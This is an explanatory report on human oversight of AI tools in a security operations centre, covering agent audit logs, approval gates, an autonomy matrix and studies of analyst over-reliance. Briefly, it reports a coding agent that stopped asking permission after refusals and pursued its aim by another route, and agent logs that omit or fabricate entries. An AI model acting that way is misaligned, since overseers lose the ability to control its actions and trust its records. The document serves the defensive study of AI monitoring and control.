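Missing entries are a separate problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry in their tests, but they say they can't guarantee that every event reaches their recorder. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can check the records of AI agents. A hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. In all sixteen agent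 frameworks that the study examined, only the software running the agent wrote the agent's record.

A SOC often already has a second record of the AI tool's blocks, because the firewall keeps its own log. A block that appears only in the firewall's log suggests that the tool's log is missing an entry, while one that appears only in the tool's log may have failed or never happened. The comparison works best if the tool has its own firewall account, because otherwise a person using the same login might have made the block that is missing from the tool's log.

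### What good records cost

The protection takes little storage. The flight recorder added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event on synthetic workloads. If a SOC handles 10,000 alerts a day and records 20 steps for each, the protection adds about 102 megabytes a day, or 37 gigabytes a year. The recorded contents can take up far more, since a single search may return thousands of log lines.

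Those contents are also sensitive. A full trace copies whatever the agent read, including passwords that administrators typed into commands, and the copy may sit in a store with looser access rules than the SIEM. Replacing an IPv4 address with its plain hash offers little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and a computer can hash them all to find the match.

Encryption is a better basis for deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that erases the encrypted contents of entries after the retention period but keeps the entries and their hashes. The chain still verifies, so an auditor can prove that a decision took place and what its outcome was but, like the auditor in March, can't read the text behind it.

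Sharing restrictions can require a company to break the link between a verdict and its evidence. WEB-04's web log is tagged "internal", so the company can't send log entry W-5310 to the firm that manages its firewall. Feed A's listing is TLP:GREEN, which permits sharing within the security community, so the company could send the listing's identifier, confidence and expiry date with the verdict, along with a case number for the withheld evidence. The firm couldn't check the log entry, but it would know that the entry existed and whom to ask about it.

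Checking sources also takes analysts' time. The heaviest users in the university SOC study typically closed a ticket in under ten minutes. If a draft contained 15 statements and each took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would add 7.5 minutes. It makes more sense to check the statements that the action depends on. For WEB-04, the analyst would check that the server contacted this address, that the listing was valid and that the second listing was independent.

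Well-structured records can save some time in later investigations. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic records for decisions made by applying an agent's safety rules. A search by field returned only relevant entries, while about one in 77 of the entries returned by a plain text search was relevant.

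## Human approval before an action

With an approval step in the WEB-04 case, the AI tool could prepare a firewall block for 203.0.113.7, but the firewall would not receive the command until an analyst approved it. The analyst might notice that a supplier uses the same address, which most fixed rules would miss. Approval only works if the analyst is available, has the right facts and reads them.

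### Which actions need approval

A team can decide which actions should wait for approval by considering how easily each could be reversed, how far a mistake would reach, which asset it affects and what the tool has read. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but an email that the tool has purged may be gone for good. Disabling one account inconveniences one person, while changing a company-wide firewall rule can affect everyone. The asset matters because the same command may isolate either a laptop or a domain controller. If the tool has read text that an outsider could have written, that text may have prompted the action it proposes.

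For WEB-04, these considerations conflict. The team can easily lift a block, which favours blocking automatically. But the address belongs to a shared hosting service, so it is unclear what else a block would affect, and the AI tool has read a field that the remote party wrote. These are good reasons to ask a person first.

Setting approval rules requires some knowledge from outside the SOC. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at Dariel, told IT-Online that leadership should say which processes the organisation can't afford to interrupt, and security staff should then configure the controls to match. Slankamenac would let agents take easily reversed actions with little or no approval and prohibit some others.

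### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework published by a practitioner in 2026, turns these judgements into a written policy. It draws on older ideas, such as the automation levels used for self-driving cars, but it is a proposal, with no measurements of whether it reduces mistakes.

Each row of the matrix covers one workflow, such as isolating machines after an alert. The team sets a level of autonomy separately for each of five classes of action:

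| Class | What it covers | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Searching WEB-04's web log |
| Write | A change that the tool can undo itself in the same system | Isolating a laptop |
| Send | Communicating outside the team | Emailing the supplier |
| Spend | Committing money or other resources | Buying extra lookups from a reputation service |
| Delete | Removing something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can restore | Purging an email |

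The five levels describe how independently the tool may act:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, advisory | The tool recommends and drafts, and a person acts |
| L2, supervised | The tool acts after a person approves each action |
| L3, conditional | The tool acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, independent | The tool acts alone, and a person audits the results afterwards |

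One agent can therefore search logs at L4 while it needs approval for every isolation at L2. The step from L2 to L3 gives the tool the most additional authority, because at L3 it acts without a person approving each action.

Quarantining a file counts as Delete rather than Write, because restoring the file depends on a saved copy that the security product may later discard. Killing a process also counts as Delete, because it destroys the contents of the process's memory, including possible evidence.

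A firewall block is a Write only if the tool also has permission to lift it. Giving the tool that permission makes its blocks look safer, but it also lets a manipulated tool lift a block on a real attacker.

The matrix classifies code and playbooks by their effects, so permission to fill in a severity field that triggers blocks counts as permission to block addresses.

A row for the WEB-04 case might look like this:

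| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Blocking outside addresses after an alert |
| Autonomy | Read L4, Write L2, Send L1 |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, by name and title |
| Gate | An analyst approves each block, and the network lead approves any that affects a supplier |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | A block could cut off a business partner, so each one expires after an hour |
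| Review | After two wrong blocks in a quarter or a change of model, and in any case by 31 March |

The accountable person answers for what the tool does and decides whether to renew its authority. If nobody renews the row by 31 March, every level above L2 drops to L2. In this row only reading is above L2, so an analyst would then have to approve each log search. This inconvenience is meant to push the accountable person to decide.

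A tool can gain more autonomy through a good record. In the framework's example, three months of accurate isolations can justify L3 for high-confidence detections, with a limit of five workstations per incident. That may be weak evidence, because a tool that wrongly isolates 14% of its targets still has about a one in 20 chance of getting 20 in a row right.

When a tool reads untrusted content, the matrix keeps high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions at L2 or below, or tightens their limits. Since most alerts contain untrusted content, a SOC that follows the matrix will send many actions to people for approval.

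### A poor request and a good one

Suppose the analyst on duty receives this request:

> WEB-04 has contacted a malicious address. Two threat feeds confirm the threat. Confidence: high.
>
> Block 203.0.113.7?
>
> Approve / Reject

The request is short and clear, but it leaves out that feed B copied feed A and that feed A's listing had expired. The analyst also can't tell which machines the block would affect, how long it would last or who else uses the address. Checking the request would require repeating the investigation, so a busy analyst would probably click "Approve" without checking.

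With some further invented details, a better version could look like this:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Deny all traffic between the company's machines and 203.0.113.7 for 60 minutes |
| Target | An outside address on a shared hosting service |
| Tool's reason | WEB-04 contacted an address that appears in a threat feed |
| Evidence for | W-5310: one connection on 28 November at 02:14. A-4471: feed A, confidence 60 |
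| Evidence against | A-4471 expired on 14 November. B-9020 is a copy of A-4471. A supplier uses this address |
| Not yet checked | Which program on WEB-04 opened the connection |
| Untrusted text | The tool read the user agent in W-5310, which the remote party wrote |
| How to undo it | Disable firewall rule FW-118, which takes about a minute |
| If nobody answers | No block, and the request goes to the on-call lead after 15 minutes |
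| Choices | Block for all machines, block for WEB-04 only, reject, or ask for more evidence |

The analyst can open each identifier and read the original record. Given these facts, they might block the address only for WEB-04 and ask which program opened the connection.

As with source tags, ordinary code should fill in everything in the approval request except the tool's reason. The approval should cover only the exact command shown, so any later change to the address, scope or duration needs a new request.

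Approval requests often fail because they show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

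Someone who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, from one that leaves out the action's arguments to one that shows the earlier steps and the combined consequences. In a SOC, if the tool has already isolated 30 laptops that morning, a request to isolate another should show that count.

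The choices on the approval screen also affect what the reviewer can decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that offer only "allow" or "deny" and others that let the reviewer add comments or make changes. If the screen didn't offer a narrower block, the WEB-04 analyst would have to either cut off the supplier or leave the connection open.

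Rejecting an action should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A form that requires a written reason for rejection but not for approval could have the same effect.

### How many proposals people can check

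Suppose an AI tool proposes 200 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one:

200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

This is more than a full shift for an analyst who does nothing else. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, some wrong actions still run:

200 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 1.2 a day

Reviewers catch 2.8 of the four daily errors, but they approve the rest, so about 36 wrong actions still run each month. Reviewers also reject good proposals. If they turn down 5% of the 196 correct ones each day, they stop about ten useful actions, more than three times the number of errors they catch.

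A volume of 200 proposals isn't extreme. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, so 200 proposals would be about one for every 15 alerts. Fuchs also cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace.

The team could instead send only the 40 riskiest proposals to a person, which would take two hours. Suppose three of the four wrong proposals are among those 40 and the fourth runs unchecked. The result depends on whether reviewers do better with a shorter queue:

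| Assumption | Wrong actions a day if people review all 200 | Wrong actions a day if people review 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers always catch 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of errors among 200, but 90% among 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Reviewing everything prevents more errors if people stay equally attentive, but a shorter queue can be safer if they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that safety is highest when the system escalates fewer than all actions. This result comes from a model, not observations of people, so it doesn't show what level of escalation is safest for a particular SOC.

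The counts also don't reflect how serious each mistake is. If the team chooses the 40 well, the error that runs unchecked will be one that it can easily reverse. A short queue also leaves reviewers some spare capacity if an attacker triggers alerts to exhaust them.

### A trial with planted errors

The 70% catch rate in this example is an assumption, and a trial with security analysts suggests it may be too high. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company, and each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless.

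Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without AI and 56 to see the agent's verdict with a short explanation. Another 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen, but didn't know an agent was involved. The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, a malicious email labeled harmless and a harmless email labeled malicious, both with plausible explanations.

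| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly identified | Analyst was right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly identified | Analyst was right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Analyst was wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | Analyst was wrong | 46% | 17% |

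The AI's wrong "harmless" verdicts did the most damage. Analysts who saw one missed the malicious email almost three times as often as those who worked without AI. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern among models that read notes about code.

The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant for false alarms, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. But review caught fewer than half of these errors. If reviewers caught the same share of errors in the 200 daily proposals, about 2.2 wrong actions would run each day instead of 1.2.

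Under the setting that matched the original emails, the agent also helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to analysts skipping emails that the agent had marked harmless, and recommends skipping them because people mostly agree with those verdicts. But analysts who reviewed malicious emails that the agent had wrongly marked harmless still caught 54% of them, and would have caught none without that review.

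Each analyst in the trial saw only one planted error of each type, and classifying an email is simpler than approving a containment action. The trial also doesn't show what happens after months of routine use. It is still much stronger evidence than surveys that ask analysts whether they think they check carefully.

A smaller experiment tested how an AI tool should explain its recommendation. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts. Each person handled four alerts with each style of explanation:

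| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Less experienced participants tended to accept the written reasons uncritically. Explaining what would change the recommendation improved accuracy but took more effort. For WEB-04, such an explanation might read "without feed A's listing, the tool would not propose a block", which would point the analyst to the expired record.

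Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, treats the findings as preliminary because the sample was small. The study also had no group working without AI recommendations, so the results can't show whether participants did better with any of these explanations than they would have without AI.

### What SOC practitioners say about over-reliance

The interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggest why people stop checking. The researchers interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, for an average of 79 minutes each. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. A short survey screened candidates, but the findings come from the interviews and from exercises on a shared online whiteboard.

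In one exercise, participants rated five risks that the researchers had chosen. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, above invented output, bias, declining model performance and data leaks. Participants mainly feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

They blamed inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity and the persuasive way models present wrong answers. Some also thought that analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system. One manager described how a team might skip a review because the tool has worked well, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

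Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted review. But if every extra false alarm becomes an approval request, the policy adds to the workload and fatigue that they blamed for over-reliance.

Participants also disagreed about explanations and sources. Many wanted them so they could check answers, but one analyst warned that citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer observed that models can give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions. The study reports no views on read-only access as a safeguard, although the participants who test defences worried about AI tools with powerful permissions.

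These are opinions from people who volunteered to discuss language models, mostly in Western Europe. Presenting the risks in advance may have made them seem more important. The interviews help explain how over-reliance might develop, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Permission requests in software development

Software developers have more experience with approval prompts, because coding agents often ask before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

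Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Since people tend to overstate how careful they are, the real figures may be worse.

Respondents' caution depended on the action, much as the Security Autonomy Matrix recommends. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access than other requests, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative rights (56.1%).

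After an analyst rejects a request, an AI tool may pursue the same aim another way. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach stayed within the limits they had set. In the WEB-04 case, an analyst might reject the block because of the supplier, and the tool might then propose blocking the hosting company's whole address range. The analyst needs a way to reject the aim as well as the command.

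Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This could mean that people approve without reading, but the number alone doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of an AI tool's proposals if 98% of them were right.

A better test is to plant wrong proposals and count how many of them reviewers reject. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with a safeguard that stops the test actions from running. It also suggests measuring how long approvals take and rechecking a sample of them. If an analyst approves each request in four seconds, the tool is in practice acting without supervision, even if the policy requires approval.

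Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' own policies blocked fewer of those seven than asking for approval of each action or letting another model decide. Many people set their policies to "ask", which meant they still had to respond to an approval prompt.

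None of this evidence transfers directly to a SOC. Developers usually work on their own projects and can often restore an earlier version, while analysts' actions during an attack may affect other people's systems. Training may also make a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Cadets also differ from the public in other ways, so training may not fully explain the gap.

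### Waiting for approval or acting first

The main argument for approval is that a person can catch errors that no rule covers. In the university SOC study, an analyst closed a ticket as benign even though the AI companion had wrongly reported malware on the machine. Approval also shows who agreed to an action, which matters when a customer asks why its connection failed. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they had enough time and accurate information. An analyst who approved the poor WEB-04 request would be blamed for a false statement that the tool wrote.

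Waiting for approval does the most harm during an attack. WEB-04 made its connection at 02:14. If the first analyst arrives at 08:00, an approval that would otherwise take three minutes takes almost six hours, and an intruder can use that time to reach other machines. A team that requires approval at all hours therefore needs someone always on call.

The tool can avoid this delay by containing the threat immediately. A person then reviews the action and has the authority to reverse it. Slankamenac suggests that some processes could tolerate false alarms in one or two percent of actions, which someone would reverse by hand. At 200 actions a day, that person would reverse two to four.

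An analyst in the SOC interviews argued similarly that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That delay may be acceptable for an office worker, but not for a doctor on a night shift. Acting before approval works when someone will notice a mistake quickly and the harm until then is small. It is unsuitable for purging email or shutting down a domain controller.

A team can also recheck a random sample of actions after they have run. If it samples 20 of the 200 each day and 2% are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

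1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Over five days, the chance rises to about 87%. Sampling won't prevent the other errors, but it shows whether the tool is getting worse and whether approvers are missing mistakes. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, since it could influence them.

The same reasoning supports asking approvers to decide before they see the AI tool's answer. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, this reduces over-reliance on AI, while AI explanations can increase it unless they are easy to verify. The analyst would read the WEB-04 evidence, record whether they would block the address, and only then see the proposal. If each case took eight minutes instead of three, 200 cases would take almost 27 hours, but 20 high-impact cases would take less than three hours.

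*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers a related reason to show evidence without a recommendation. Participants in its experiment had similar overall accuracy whatever kind of help they received, but those who saw AI recommendations required less evidence before accepting a conclusion. Support centred on hypotheses did not have this effect. For WEB-04, the tool could list evidence that the server is compromised beside evidence for ordinary traffic, without recommending either conclusion.

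These methods can work together. At 02:14, the tool could block 203.0.113.7 for WEB-04 alone until 08:30 without approval, because the supplier could still connect to other machines. A company-wide block would wait for the on-call lead's approval. At 08:00, an analyst would review the evidence before seeing the tool's verdict, then decide whether to lift, extend or widen the block.
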